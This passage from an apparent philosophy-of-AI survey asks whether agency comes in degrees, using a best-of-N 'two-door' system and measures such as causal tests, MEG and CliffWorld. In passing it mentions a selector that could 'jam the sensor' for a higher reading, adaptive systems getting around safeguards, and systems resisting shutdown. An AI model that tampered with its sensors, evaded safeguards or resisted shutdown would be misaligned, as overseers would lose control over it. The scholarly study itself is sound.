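Kenton and colleagues proved that their algorithms label every variable correctly if five assumptions hold. One is that every agent plays optimally under every change to the mechanisms. The two-door system violates this assumption because it fails with probability 2^(−N). More guesses reduce this shortfall, but they cannot remove it when outcomes are noisy. Suppose that, as with the mouse's ice, each door opens onto its own side with probability 0.75 and onto the other side otherwise, independently each time. A quarter of the guesses that find food in a trial then name the wrong door. Plain best-of-N with one trial per guess therefore names the right door at most 75% of the time, however large N is, whereas an optimal player would always name it. A selector could do better by trying each guess several times.

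The algorithms still give an answer when the assumptions fail, and Kenton and colleagues list weaker conditions under which the algorithms find every decision but may also produce false positives. The two-door system is a false positive to anyone who thinks filtering is never agency. The full theorem rules out false positives through another of the five assumptions, that only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows. But that assumption is the point in dispute. If a filter that is not an agent can have such an arrow, the assumption is false and the theorem does not apply. The theorem therefore shows that the procedure finds agents of the kind the definition describes, but not whether the definition is right.

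Later work relaxes the demand for optimal play. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, keep the idea that agents adapt when the consequences of their actions change, but allow some regret, meaning a shortfall in expected utility compared with the best policy. They define adaptation as pursuing a goal competently after a change, which is more demanding than merely responding to it. The noise-free two-door system has a regret of 2^(−N) under either wiring. Jørgensen and colleagues let the modeller choose the standard of rationality, and one option is to accept any response within ε of the best. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) separates agency from competence. It defines an agent as a map from interventions to policies, and calls the agent "robustly capable" if its policy is optimal after every change in the environment.

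These standards give different answers for the same system, even if the two wirings are the only changes that count:

| Requirement | Smallest N that meets it |
|---|---|
| The output responds to the rewiring | 2 |
| It responds, with regret of at most 0.1 | 4 |
| It responds, with regret of at most 0.01 | 7 |
| It is optimal under both wirings | None |

With a tolerance ε, the threshold does depend on selection pressure, and is the first N for which 2^(−N) is no greater than ε. Someone who thinks two guesses are too few for agency may prefer this version. But the modeller chooses the tolerance, and nothing about the system favours 0.1 over 0.01. The system's success improves in the same smooth way in every row.

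In their own experiment, Jørgensen and colleagues report the degree of fit and set no tolerance. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where citizens vote on how much their country pollutes. They then changed the citizens' preferences and compared how well two models predicted the new pollution levels. One treats each country as a single agent, and the other is a baseline that always predicts the levels from before the change. The single-agent model had 95.0% less error than the baseline under a voting scheme that gives citizens an incentive to report their preferences truthfully. It had 88.6% less when the median vote decided, and 9.3% more when one randomly chosen citizen decided for each country. Some voting rules thus make a country much more like an agent than others do, but there is no obvious reduction in error at which it becomes one.

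*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition of Kenton and colleagues but adds degrees in another way, by ranking systems on how they generate actions, model outcomes and adapt. Outcome modelling, for example, ranges from noticing associations, through predicting the effects of interventions, to reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. Extra guesses would not move the two-door system up any of these scales, because it generates and selects in the same way at every N and has no model of outcomes.

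### What an experiment can detect

The verdict so far assumes that the exact probabilities are known, but an experimenter has to estimate them from a finite number of runs. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that complete precision would take infinitely many. The problem is like telling a fair coin from a slightly biased one. According to *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010), if the bias is about ε, this takes on the order of 1/ε² flips. *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017) adds the effect of the permitted error rate δ, which multiplies the number by log(1/δ). Halving the bias therefore requires about four times as many runs, while squaring the error rate, say from 1 in 20 to 1 in 400, only doubles the number.

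For the two-door system at N = 2, a standard calculation gives the number of runs needed under each wiring for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level:

| Probability that the selector uses the scores, s | Gap | Runs needed per wiring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | About 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | About 60 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | About 1,600 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | About 157,000 |

An experimenter who does 1,600 runs per wiring will usually detect a response at s = 0.1 and usually miss one at s = 0.01. If they test many values of s and plot where they detect a response, agency will seem to begin near 0.1. With a hundred times as many runs, it will seem to begin near 0.01. The apparent threshold depends on the number of runs, much as the clever proof in the earlier example seemed out of reach until someone drew enough samples.

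Some methods for discovering causal structure use a cut-off of this kind. *Deriving Causal Order from Single-Variable Interventions* (2024) assumes that every causal path shows up as a change in distribution larger than a threshold ε, and *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) describes later work that relies on the same assumption. With ε = 0.1, such a method would find no response in the two-door system until s passed 0.2. A cut-off is sensible when data are noisy, but the resulting line depends on the choice of ε. Richens and Everitt meet a similar limit when they infer an environment's structure from an agent's policies. If the agent's regret is above zero, some weak causal relations may be impossible to identify.

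A system may also fail to respond because it did not detect the change. Researchers now run practical tests similar to the rewiring test on language-model agents. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) presents a method for altering agents' command-line environments so that they must adapt to succeed, without changing the objective or making the task unsolvable. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents explore environments whose rules change and report their assessments of the rules. These assessments were identical before and after a change in 36.3% of eligible episodes. The figure was 65.6% for GPT-6-Luna and 54.2% for Qwen3.8-27B.

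GPT-6-Luna can still be an agent in the two-thirds of episodes where it fails the test, because the definition concerns what a system would do if the change reached it. These agents often settled on an incomplete picture of their environment, so they could miss a change to a factor they had overlooked. The two-door system never has this problem, because its copies always match the original layout. It passes the test more reliably than GPT-6-Luna, a far more capable system, partly because its designer arranged for every change to reach the trials.

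## Why agency is often treated as a matter of degree

The causal test counts a system as an agent if it does any selection at all, so it groups a system whose behaviour is almost random with a firm that sets prices. Many philosophers and biologists avoid this result by holding that a system can have more or less agency. Much of their case goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who began by asking how we predict behaviour.

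### Predicting a system from its goals

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to its material make-up. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for. From the intentional stance, one treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett argues that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in abundance really does have beliefs and desires.

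Dennett's account does not include every object that can be described as wanting something. One could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is, but this adds no predictive power, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose the desire to fit. With people and animals, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict behavior. A physicist of unlimited ability could make the predictions without it, but Dennett thinks that such a physicist would still miss something objective. For example, a stockbroker can order 500 shares with countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, all with the same effect on the market, and a description of the particles alone does not reveal that these movements are interchangeable.

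We can credit a thermostat with a few beliefs, such as that the room is too cold, but the same device could equally control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett imagines gradually giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition narrows the range of settings in which the device would work, and so gives us more reason to say that its internal states are about this room and its temperature. There is "no magic moment" at which it starts to represent the world. A thermostat and a person differ in degree, but by so much that understanding the first tells us very little about the second.

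By this standard the two-door system is close to the simple thermostat. Its selector would work just as well on passwords or medicines, however many guesses it receives. The intentional stance does predict the system's behaviour. An observer who assumes that it wants the food and knows where the food is will predict its choice correctly 93.75% of the time at N = 4, and will also predict the switch after the doors are rewired. This accuracy grows smoothly with N, and the formal measure MEG also builds on the idea of predicting behaviour from an assumed goal. But anyone who knows the system's design can make these predictions just as easily without mentioning a goal.

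Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* explains when mentioning a goal is worthwhile. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours, but the goal unites them. In the two-door system, one short mechanism ("try each guess and keep one that worked") covers everything the system does at every N, so more guesses make the goal description more accurate but no more useful.

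### Kinds without a first member

Gradualists also argue from evolution. An essay on the website Edge points out that every one of our ancestors belonged to the same species as its own parents and children, even though the chain leads back to an animal that was also an ancestor of chimpanzees. Dennett makes a similar point with a deliberately bad argument: every mammal has a mammal for a mother, so if there had ever been one mammal, there would have been infinitely many, but there have been only finitely many, so there have never been any.

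Gustafsson (2023), in *Dennett's prime-mammal objection to the consequence argument*, identifies Dennett's prime-mammal argument as a sorites paradox, in which a long series of harmless-looking steps leads to an absurd conclusion. In the best-known version, someone removes grains from a heap one at a time. The usual reply is that the key term is vague, so we can reject the premise that every mammal has a mammal for a mother without naming the first mammal. Gustafsson disputes Dennett's use of the argument in the debate over free will, but not this diagnosis.

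In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, the biologist Michael Levin (2022) extends the reasoning from ancestry to engineering. He notes that researchers can now combine living cells and machinery in any proportion, from 95% human and 5% machine to the reverse. No percentage seems a plausible place for agency to begin, and Levin concludes that there is no dividing line, or at least that nobody has proposed a convincing one.

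We can construct the same kind of series for selection by keeping N = 2 and raising s, the probability that the selector uses the scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001. No single step looks large enough to turn a non-agent into an agent, but a series of small steps can still cross an exact line. A bank balance can fall one penny at a time and still go into debt at a precise point. The causal test draws such a line just above s = 0. Levin's hybrids make the proportion of living tissue look like a poor criterion, but an experimenter could still test any of them for adaptation.

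The argument from small steps works only if "agent" is vague, like "mammal", rather than exact, like "in debt". Ordinary usage supports the claim that it is vague, since few people would confidently call the system an agent at s = 0.001. A defender of the causal test can reply that theories often make everyday words more exact, and the small steps don't show which view is right.

### Which methods of control work

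Levin also proposes placing systems on the continuum along an "axis of persuadability", according to which methods change their behaviour most efficiently. To change what a mechanical clock does, one has to alter its parts. One can change a thermostat's target temperature without knowing how the device will reach it. Rewards and punishments work on many animals, and a person may change course after hearing a good argument. The closer a system is to the human end of the axis, the less one needs to know about its internal workings to change its behaviour.

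Only experiments can show where a system belongs on the continuum of agency. Suppose we want a pigeon to distinguish videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. Controlling its individual neurons would be impractically difficult, but people can train it because the pigeon works out most of the task itself. People can also credit a system with too much agency. A vacuum flask keeps hot drinks hot and cold drinks cold, but a theory of what the flask knows would not improve on basic thermodynamics.

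The two-door system belongs near the thermostat. An operator can reverse its target by scoring empty doors instead of food, without changing the generator. Arguments have no effect on the system, and neither do rewards, because a pure filter carries nothing over from one run to the next. Increasing the number of guesses, N, makes rescoring more reliable but never makes the system trainable. After the reversal, the system opens an empty door 75% of the time at N = 2 and 99.9% of the time at N = 10.

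### Profiles instead of a single scale

Levin warns that his axis does not rank beings from lower to higher, since cognitive capacities vary in many directions. MacDermott and colleagues, also gradualists, list eight dimensions along which agency varies, four of which are aspects of adaptation. When N is at least 2, the two-door system has the following profile on these dimensions.

| Dimension | What it measures | Effect of more guesses |
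|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | The range of options | None; there are two doors |
| Influence | How much the choice affects the world | None; the system opens one door |
| Speed of adaptation | How soon behaviour responds to a change | None if the trials run in parallel; slower if they run one by one |
| Effectiveness of adaptation | How well the system does after a change | Success rises from 75% towards 100% |
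| Robustness | Which changes in the environment it can handle | None with two doors |
| Retargetability | Which changes of goal it can handle | None; a new scoring rule works from N = 2 |
| Coherence | How similar the goal is across decisions | None; there is only one decision |
| Self-preservation | Whether it acts to keep itself going | None |

A more varied generator can also make a system more robust. If the environment changes so that only one candidate in 100 succeeds, a best-of-N system finds a successful candidate 4% of the time at N = 4 and 99% of the time at N = 500. For a system that writes software, drawing more samples makes it more likely that some version passes the tests after the surrounding code has changed. But other features of agency change little. More samples do not give the system a project that continues next week or a tendency to avoid being switched off, unless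 the generator already proposes candidates with those features.

Profiles make overall comparisons harder. MacDermott and colleagues rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat, but they note that the Go-playing program AlphaGo is more coherent than a human and has far fewer degrees of freedom. For such cases, the philosopher Leonard Dung proposes in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025) that one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, the two-door system has more agency at N = 4 than at N = 2 if the trials run in parallel. The system cannot outrank a fish at any N, even if it finds food more reliably, because a fish has many more options and acts to stay alive.

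One could force a ranking by averaging the scores. If each of the eight dimensions runs from 0 to 1 and all have equal weight, effectiveness adds at most one eighth to the average. Giving effectiveness more weight would change the ranking, and the list of dimensions doesn't specify the weights. Agency therefore grows smoothly with N only in a narrow sense. More guesses improve one aspect of adaptation, but in most other respects the system is no closer to a fish at N = 1,000,000 than at N = 2.

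Dung's own five dimensions lead to much the same result:

- Goal-directedness, in its minimal form, means that there are states a system aims for in many kinds of situation and maintains against disturbance. A more demanding form compares actions by the value of their expected outcomes.
- Autonomy is the ability to function without someone else's intervention. Dung gives a low score to a chatbot that does nothing until it receives a prompt.
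- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without a human acting as intermediary.
- Planning requires a learned sensitivity to things that are useful only as means to something else.
- Intentionality is acting for reasons, for which it is enough to have beliefs and be able to reflect on one's reasons.

The two-door system has some efficacy because it opens the door itself. It arguably has minimal goal-directedness once N reaches 2, since it then finds the food in either position and under either wiring, though it does nothing to keep the food afterwards. Somebody has to start each run, and the system doesn't plan or reflect. Allowing more guesses doesn't remove any of these limits.

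*Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (Longin, 2020) also calls agency gradual, but describes a scale with separate steps. The bottom step is a broad notion of agency that covers even single cells. The top step requires actions caused in the right way by beliefs and desires, a standard Longin takes from the philosopher Donald Davidson. An intermediate step might require a system to work out what others' behaviour is aimed at and to keep track of objects it has encountered, as young children do before they fully understand beliefs. Each step has its own entry conditions, so Longin's scale is a series of thresholds. The two-door system cannot move up the scale by making more guesses, because it does not track anyone's goals at any N.

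### Conditions that more guesses cannot meet

Longin's bottom step comes from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, who define minimal agency by three conditions a system must meet together. It must distinguish itself from its environment, rather than rely on an observer to draw the boundary (individuality). It must actively regulate its interaction with the environment (interactional asymmetry). It must do so according to norms it generates itself (normativity). A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three, because it maintains its own body and will die if it fails. The two-door system arguably meets only the second, because its designer decided what counts as part of the system and what counts as success, and the system is not harmed if it finds nothing.

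Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, reach a similar conclusion about current AI in general. They require a basic agent to interact with its environment, act without constant direction and change its behaviour through experience. In their view, today's systems pursue objectives that somebody else specified, within limits set by design and training, and lack the bodily engagement with the world that even bacteria have. They do treat autonomy, which they place above basic agency, as a matter of degree, on a spectrum from simple machines to mature humans. Their description of language models as unable to adapt to new contexts is dated, since the Stanford coding system revises its work over several rounds in response to results. But their point about who sets the objectives does not depend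 on how capable the systems are.

One gradualist reply is that human goals also have outside origins. At a symposium in May 2026, the philosopher Jeff Sebo warned against holding AI to stricter standards than people, who are themselves shaped by biology and upbringing (summarised by Facal, 2026, in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*). This answers the complaint about origins, but not the one that nothing is at stake for the system.

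We can add a stake to the two-door example. Suppose the system is powered by the food it finds and stops for good after its first miss. It then lasts an average of 16 runs at N = 4 and 1,024 at N = 10, so selection pressure directly affects its survival. Barandiaran and his colleagues would probably still object that the system does not build or repair itself. Even if they accepted the example, the stake would come from the new power supply, because the selection works as before.

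Another reply is that a system can meet the conditions to different degrees. At the same symposium, Barandiaran and Clémence Bergerot used nearly the same three conditions but reached different conclusions. Barandiaran concluded that current AI is intelligence without agency. Bergerot found rudimentary forms of all three features in systems that learn from rewards, and concluded that AI has varying degrees of agency-like capacities. Longin had already argued that AI systems meet the conditions outright, partly because their programmers give them goals. That reading would probably count even the two-door system at N = 1 as an agent, although no selection takes place there. The disagreement is mostly about what it takes for a norm to be a system's own, and treating agency as a matter of degree does not resolve it.

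Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, separate two questions that are often conflated in these debates. The first is whether a biological entity is even a candidate for having goals, which they decide with a yes-or-no test. An entity passes if it could maintain itself and reproduce when placed at random within its normal environment. Most organisms and many insect colonies pass, while genes and most organs fail because they work only when connected in a particular way. The second question is whether an explanation that mentions goals is useful, which it can be even for an entity that fails the test.

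Bourrat and Barron's test gives a definite answer only after someone has chosen the environment. Some stretches of DNA can copy themselves around the genome only with proteins that other such stretches produce. They pass the test if those proteins are present and fail otherwise. Bourrat and Barron limit the test to biology, but the two-door system would clearly fail it at every N, since it cannot reproduce. Failing would leave open whether it is useful to describe the system as trying to find food.

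DiFrisco and Gawne doubt that such descriptions are useful even for organisms. In *Biological agency*, they criticise the view, defended for instance in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, that all living things are agents. They argue that there is no evidence that this view can advance experimental research, and that feedback mechanisms produced by natural selection better explain the behaviour in question. Levin's best answer is that treating something as an agent can suggest new experiments. Researchers who looked for learning in models of gene networks found that the networks could form associations, which might lead to new ways of timing drug doses. This is a real gain, though DiFrisco and Gawne could reply that "learning" and "feedback" describe the finding well enough without "agency". They seem right about the two-door system, because its mechanism already explains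 everything it does.

### Real differences and zero points

Gradualism does not imply that there is no real difference between agents and other things, just as the lack of a first mammal does not imply that mammals are no different from fish. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), which describes agency by profiles on seven dimensions, compares a sponge larva with a grain of sand in a current. The two may follow similar paths, but the larva swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a suitable place to settle, while the sand goes wherever the water carries it. That difference is real whether or not there is an exact boundary between them. Dennett (2018) ranks creatures by how they generate and test behaviour, and likewise describes the stages in his ranking as simplified landmarks within a gradual process.

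A property can come in degrees without having a zero point, so treating agency as a matter of degree does not by itself bring back a threshold. People could tell that one thing was warmer than another long before anyone knew that there was a lowest possible temperature. Dung's account does have a zero, however, because a system without minimal goal-directedness is not an agent at all, whatever its other abilities. His example is a robot that chooses its movements entirely at random, and the two-door system at N = 1 is much the same.

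A zero point, such as s = 0 in the causal test, separates having none of a property from having some. A gradualist can accept such a line and deny that crossing it matters much, just as a person with one penny has some money but is not rich. Dung's zero is also less exact than it appears, because on his account a system has a goal if attributing one helps us predict, understand or control its behaviour, and such help comes in degrees. Even Levin, who rejects any line between real and apparent cognition, has a zero in practice, because treating the vacuum flask as a knower adds nothing. The causal test and gradualism are compatible on this point, since the test can identify where adaptation is absent and a profile can describe what a system has beyond that.

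### Cut-offs chosen for a purpose

People often need a yes-or-no answer about something that varies by degree. Many countries let citizens vote at 18, although judgement develops gradually. The rule is useful because officials can apply it easily and consistently, and a country that chose 16 would not be making a mistake about human development.

A cut-off for agency can work in the same way. Suppose a laboratory must decide which versions of the two-door system to audit, because a system that adapts to changes may find ways around its safeguards. Leaving a system unaudited has an expected cost of 100 times its gap under rewiring. The gap is 0.5 at N = 2, 0.75 at N = 3, 0.875 at N = 4 and 0.9375 at N = 5. If an audit costs 60, it is worthwhile from N = 3. The cut-off moves to N = 2 if the price falls to 40, and to N = 5 if it rises to 90. The systems are the same in all three cases, so the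 cut-off depends on the laboratory's costs and doesn't mark a natural boundary.

The purpose also determines which dimension to use. According to Facal's summary, Sebo recommended asking which capacities matter for the question at hand, instead of whether an AI system is "really" an agent. A laboratory worried about systems resisting shutdown would need a cut-off for self-preservation. The two-door system scores zero on that dimension at both N = 2 and N = 2,000,000.

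## Measuring goal-directedness as selection increases

A laboratory that wants to set a cut-off on a continuum first needs a way to measure where systems lie on it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes one such measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Following Dennett's intentional stance, it defines MEG as how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

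### Four steps to a score

Their first example is a mouse that can tell whether some cheese is on its left or right. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time.

1. Choose a decision and a target. The decision here is which way the mouse moves, and the target is whether it gets the cheese. The supposed goal assigns a utility of +1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it.
2. For each level of success the mouse could have, find the most random policy that achieves it, meaning the one with the highest entropy (a measure of unpredictability). For a success rate of q, this policy moves towards the cheese with probability q, whichever side the cheese is on. It assumes a goal and a level of skill, but no other habits, such as a preference for the left.
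3. Find which of these policies best predicts the mouse's actual moves, judged by the average logarithm of the probability it gives them. The best has q = 0.8 and an average of −0.50.
4. Subtract the average for a random guess, which is ln(1/2) = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is 0.19.

The second step includes every level of skill because a model of a perfect mouse would give this mouse's mistakes a probability of zero, and so would predict it worse than a coin toss does. For a single decision, the formula is

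MEG = max over q of E[ln q(d | s) − ln(1/k)].

Here d is the option the system takes in situation s, k is the number of options, and q ranges over the policies from the second step. E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. If there are several decisions, one adds their terms.

For one decision, each policy q gives an option a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). β measures how rational the policy is, with β = 0 for random choice and a very large β for near-perfect choice. The policies differ only in β, and the best predictor is the one whose average utility equals the system's.

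MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG lies between 0 and ln k for each decision. A system that chooses uniformly at random scores 0, and one that always takes the uniquely best option scores ln k. A system that always takes the uniquely worst option also scores ln k, because choosing so consistently is unlikely to be chance. They note that such systems could be given a negative score, but they use the unsigned version for simplicity. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best β halves.

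A system also scores zero for any goal it cannot influence. Every policy then has the same success, so the most random policy with that success is the random guess, and the fourth step subtracts the random guess from itself. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that zero is hard to interpret here. If there is no cheese in the maze, zero is the highest score any mouse could get, so a mouse searching for cheese scores the same as one that is wandering. This seems right, and MacDermott and colleagues make much the same point when they describe MEG as a measure of evidence for goal-directedness and say that a lack of such evidence does not prove that there is no goal.

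Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, and argue that the result depends on how one models the choice. This objection is weaker, because if all routes have the same expected utility, the second step leaves only the random policy, and MEG is zero even if the model distinguishes the routes.

### The score for two doors

In the two-door example, the decision is which door the system opens and the target is whether it finds the food. With N guesses it succeeds with probability p = 1 − 2^(−N), wherever the food is. The best predictor opens the correct door with the same probability, so

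MEG = ln 2 − H(p), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

At N = 2, for instance, H(0.75) is 0.562, and 0.693 − 0.562 = 0.131.

| Number of guesses, N | Success rate | MEG | Divergence formula for best-of-N | Does the output respond to rewiring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 75% | 0.131 | 0.193 | Yes |
| 3 | 87.5% | 0.316 | 0.432 | Yes |
| 4 | 93.75% | 0.459 | 0.636 | Yes |
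| 10 | 99.9% | 0.685 | 1.403 | Yes |
| No limit | 100% | 0.693 | No limit | Yes |

MEG stays below the divergence formula, log N − (N − 1)/N, because the generator guesses at random. Comparing the system with a random guess is therefore the same as comparing it with its own generator, so MEG equals the true KL divergence between the system and its generator, and the formula is an upper bound on that divergence.

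The result of the causal test changes only once, at N = 2, while MEG keeps rising towards ln 2. MacDermott and colleagues label this contrast "gradualist vs essentialist". They argue that a continuous measure is truer to Dennett's view of agents, which also inspired the causal test.

MEG rises most with the third guess (N = 3), which adds 0.185, compared with 0.131 for the second and 0.143 for the fourth. The success rate, however, gains most from the second guess. The point of fastest growth therefore depends on the scale, which makes it a poor candidate for the threshold where agency starts.

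The two approaches differ most when selection is weak, as in the earlier case where N = 2 and the selector uses the scores only with probability s. The causal test's result is "yes" for any s above zero, but for small s, MEG is about s²/8, which is 0.00125 at s = 0.1 and roughly one ten-millionth at s = 0.001. On this measure, a selector that almost never uses the scores has almost no goal-directedness, which fits ordinary judgement better than "yes".

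An observer can also use MEG to estimate how many runs to watch. MEG is the average evidence per run, in natural logarithms, for the goal-directed model over random choice. Odds of 20 to 1 for the goal-directed model require total evidence of ln 20, or about 3. The system reaches this total in about 23 runs at N = 2 and seven at N = 4, but needs about 2,400 at N = 2 and s = 0.1.

### Where the success comes from

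MEG measures the behaviour of the whole system, so we cannot tell from the score alone whether the generator or the selector is responsible. Suppose we replace the blind generator with one that can smell the food and names the correct door 90% of the time. With no selection, its MEG is ln 2 − H(0.9) = 0.368, slightly more than the 0.316 of best-of-3 over blind guesses.

Adding a selector to the second generator raises its success to 99% at N = 2 and its MEG to 0.637. That MEG is far above the divergence formula's 0.193, so the formula's ceiling applies to MEG only when the generator is blind. Using the generator's own output as the baseline, instead of a random guess, isolates the selector's contribution. The divergence from that baseline is 0 with no selection and 0.071 with two draws, compared with 0.131 for the blind generator with two draws.

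MEG also depends on the number of options. With 1,000 doors and 100 blind guesses, a best-of-N system finds the food only 9.5% of the time, but its MEG is 0.344. The two-door system has a lower MEG at N = 3, even though it succeeds 87.5% of the time. The 1,000-door system scores higher because finding one door in 1,000 even occasionally is strong evidence against random choice. This makes scores hard to compare across tasks with different numbers of options.

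MEG also treats every option as equally available. In the earlier variant with a sensor, the generator very rarely proposes "jam the sensor", which gives the highest reading. At N = 13 the selector keeps the highest reading in every run, but the system's MEG for a high reading is almost zero. An agent that wanted a high reading and could jam the sensor at will would do so, but this system nearly always outputs the second-best option because the generator hasn't proposed jamming. At N = 50,000 the proposed options usually include a "jam", and MEG is 1.06 out of a possible 1.10. The selection rule is the same in both cases, so the difference in MEG comes from the options the generator supplied.

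### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row. Wind sometimes blows it up one square. It receives a reward of 10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

The researchers calculated two scores for each policy. The known-goal score uses the actual reward. The unknown-goal score, for observers who do not know what goal the system might have, is the highest MEG the researchers could find for any reward that a small neural network can represent.

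The first experiment replaced a share of the agent's best moves with random ones. These are five of the nine levels they tried:

| Share of random moves | Known-goal MEG | Unknown-goal MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Scores can far exceed ln 2 here because there are four possible moves and many decisions. As expected, they fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random. The size of the first drop is more surprising, because the optimal policy for one goal square had a known-goal score of 37.8 in the second experiment. In the two-door example, replacing a tenth of perfect choices with coin tosses lowers MEG only from 0.693 to 0.495.

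A likely reason is that a few slips near the cliff reduce the total reward so much that a mostly skilled policy scores as low as a nearly random one. The model with the same total reward is then also nearly random, so it predicts the skilled moves poorly.

The second experiment kept the policy optimal and made the task easier by enlarging the goal.

| Number of goal squares | Known-goal MEG | Unknown-goal MEG |
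|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

More policies succeed when the goal is large, so success is weaker evidence of a goal, and the known-goal score falls by about half. The unknown-goal score hardly changes, because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares and so looks strongly directed towards a narrower goal containing only those. With one goal square, the unknown-goal score should be at least as high as the known-goal score if the network can represent the actual reward. It is lower, probably because the search can stop before it finds the best reward. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the search result as a lower bound.

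### When circumstances change

MEG describes behaviour only under the conditions tested. For example, when the food is always on the left, the outcome-based selector and the fixed evaluator that prefers "left" both score 0.459 at N = 4, although the causal test distinguishes them.

Measuring MEG over a mixture of conditions combines the two approaches. If each wiring applies half the time, the outcome-based system still scores 0.459. The fixed evaluator scores zero, because it succeeds in half of all runs and no single level of skill predicts its choices better than a coin toss. MacDermott and colleagues suggest extending MEG to such interventions but leave this to future work. They also warn that two almost identical policies can receive very different scores, for example if a different first move takes them to different parts of the environment.

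Testing a system under more conditions shows only how it behaves under those conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that a system's past behaviour may not determine what it will do in a new environment, even if it always does what it believes is best and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the old environment.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. They describe two world models the AI might have, which agree on everything an observer could see in the original setting. The AI then treats patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. The two models disagree about which treatment is better for these patients. From the data, an observer can infer only that the second treatment's expected advantage, according to the AI's model, lies between −0.4 and 0.8 on an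 outcome scale from 0 to 1. This problem affects a selector that scores candidates with a learned model, but not one that tries them in a faithful copy of the new setting.

MEG can also be hard to compute. The two-door example takes one line of arithmetic, but in a task with many steps, an algorithm has to work backwards from the last step to find the model policy for a given β, compare its average utility with the system's, adjust β and repeat. The algorithm must also be able to run different policies in the environment, and MacDermott and colleagues say that the calculation may be intractable for large problems. Rajcic and Søgaard add that the standard method assumes a single agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the computation needed to solve such problems can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

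Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is provably at least as high for an earlier outcome as for a later one if the decision affects the later outcome only through the earlier one and one considers every possible utility function over each. An observer who suspects that a system has a goal for next week can therefore look for evidence in its effects tomorrow. All these scores still depend on which variables the observer chooses to measure.

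### Agent or device

MEG compares a goal with random choice, but a system can be far from random and still have no goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) instead tests whether a system's behaviour is easier to explain as that of an agent, which pursues a goal with some errors, or of a device, which maps its inputs directly to outputs. It gives the two explanations equal prior probability and updates on the behaviour with Bayes' rule.

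In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains four coloured balloons. The triangle can be modelled as an agent that might be heading for any of the balloons, or as a device that reacts only to its last move and the type of square in front of it. The table gives the negative log-likelihood of each path, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | As a device | As an agent | Better explanation |
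|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a distant balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The slow route to the distant balloon still counts as an agent's, because a simple reaction rule would be unlikely to reach the balloon. The rule "turn when facing a wall" explains the triangle's wall-following path better and more simply than a desire to avoid walls, though an observer might attribute that desire to it.

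We can apply the same formulas to 32 runs of the two-door system, with the food on each side 16 times and the number of successes equal to the average for that N. The device explanation uses a separate probability of opening each door for each position of the food, while the agent explanation uses a single error rate in seeking the food. The probability that the system is an agent is 0.71 at N = 1, 0.73 at N = 2, 0.78 at N = 3 and 0.82 at N = 4. Even pure guessing slightly favours the agent explanation, which has one adjustable number instead of two. The result depends little on selection pressure, since "opens the door with the food" is about as simple a description as "wants the food". Orseau and colleagues make the same point about the thermostat, which they place on the border between devices and agents.

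### Tests on language models

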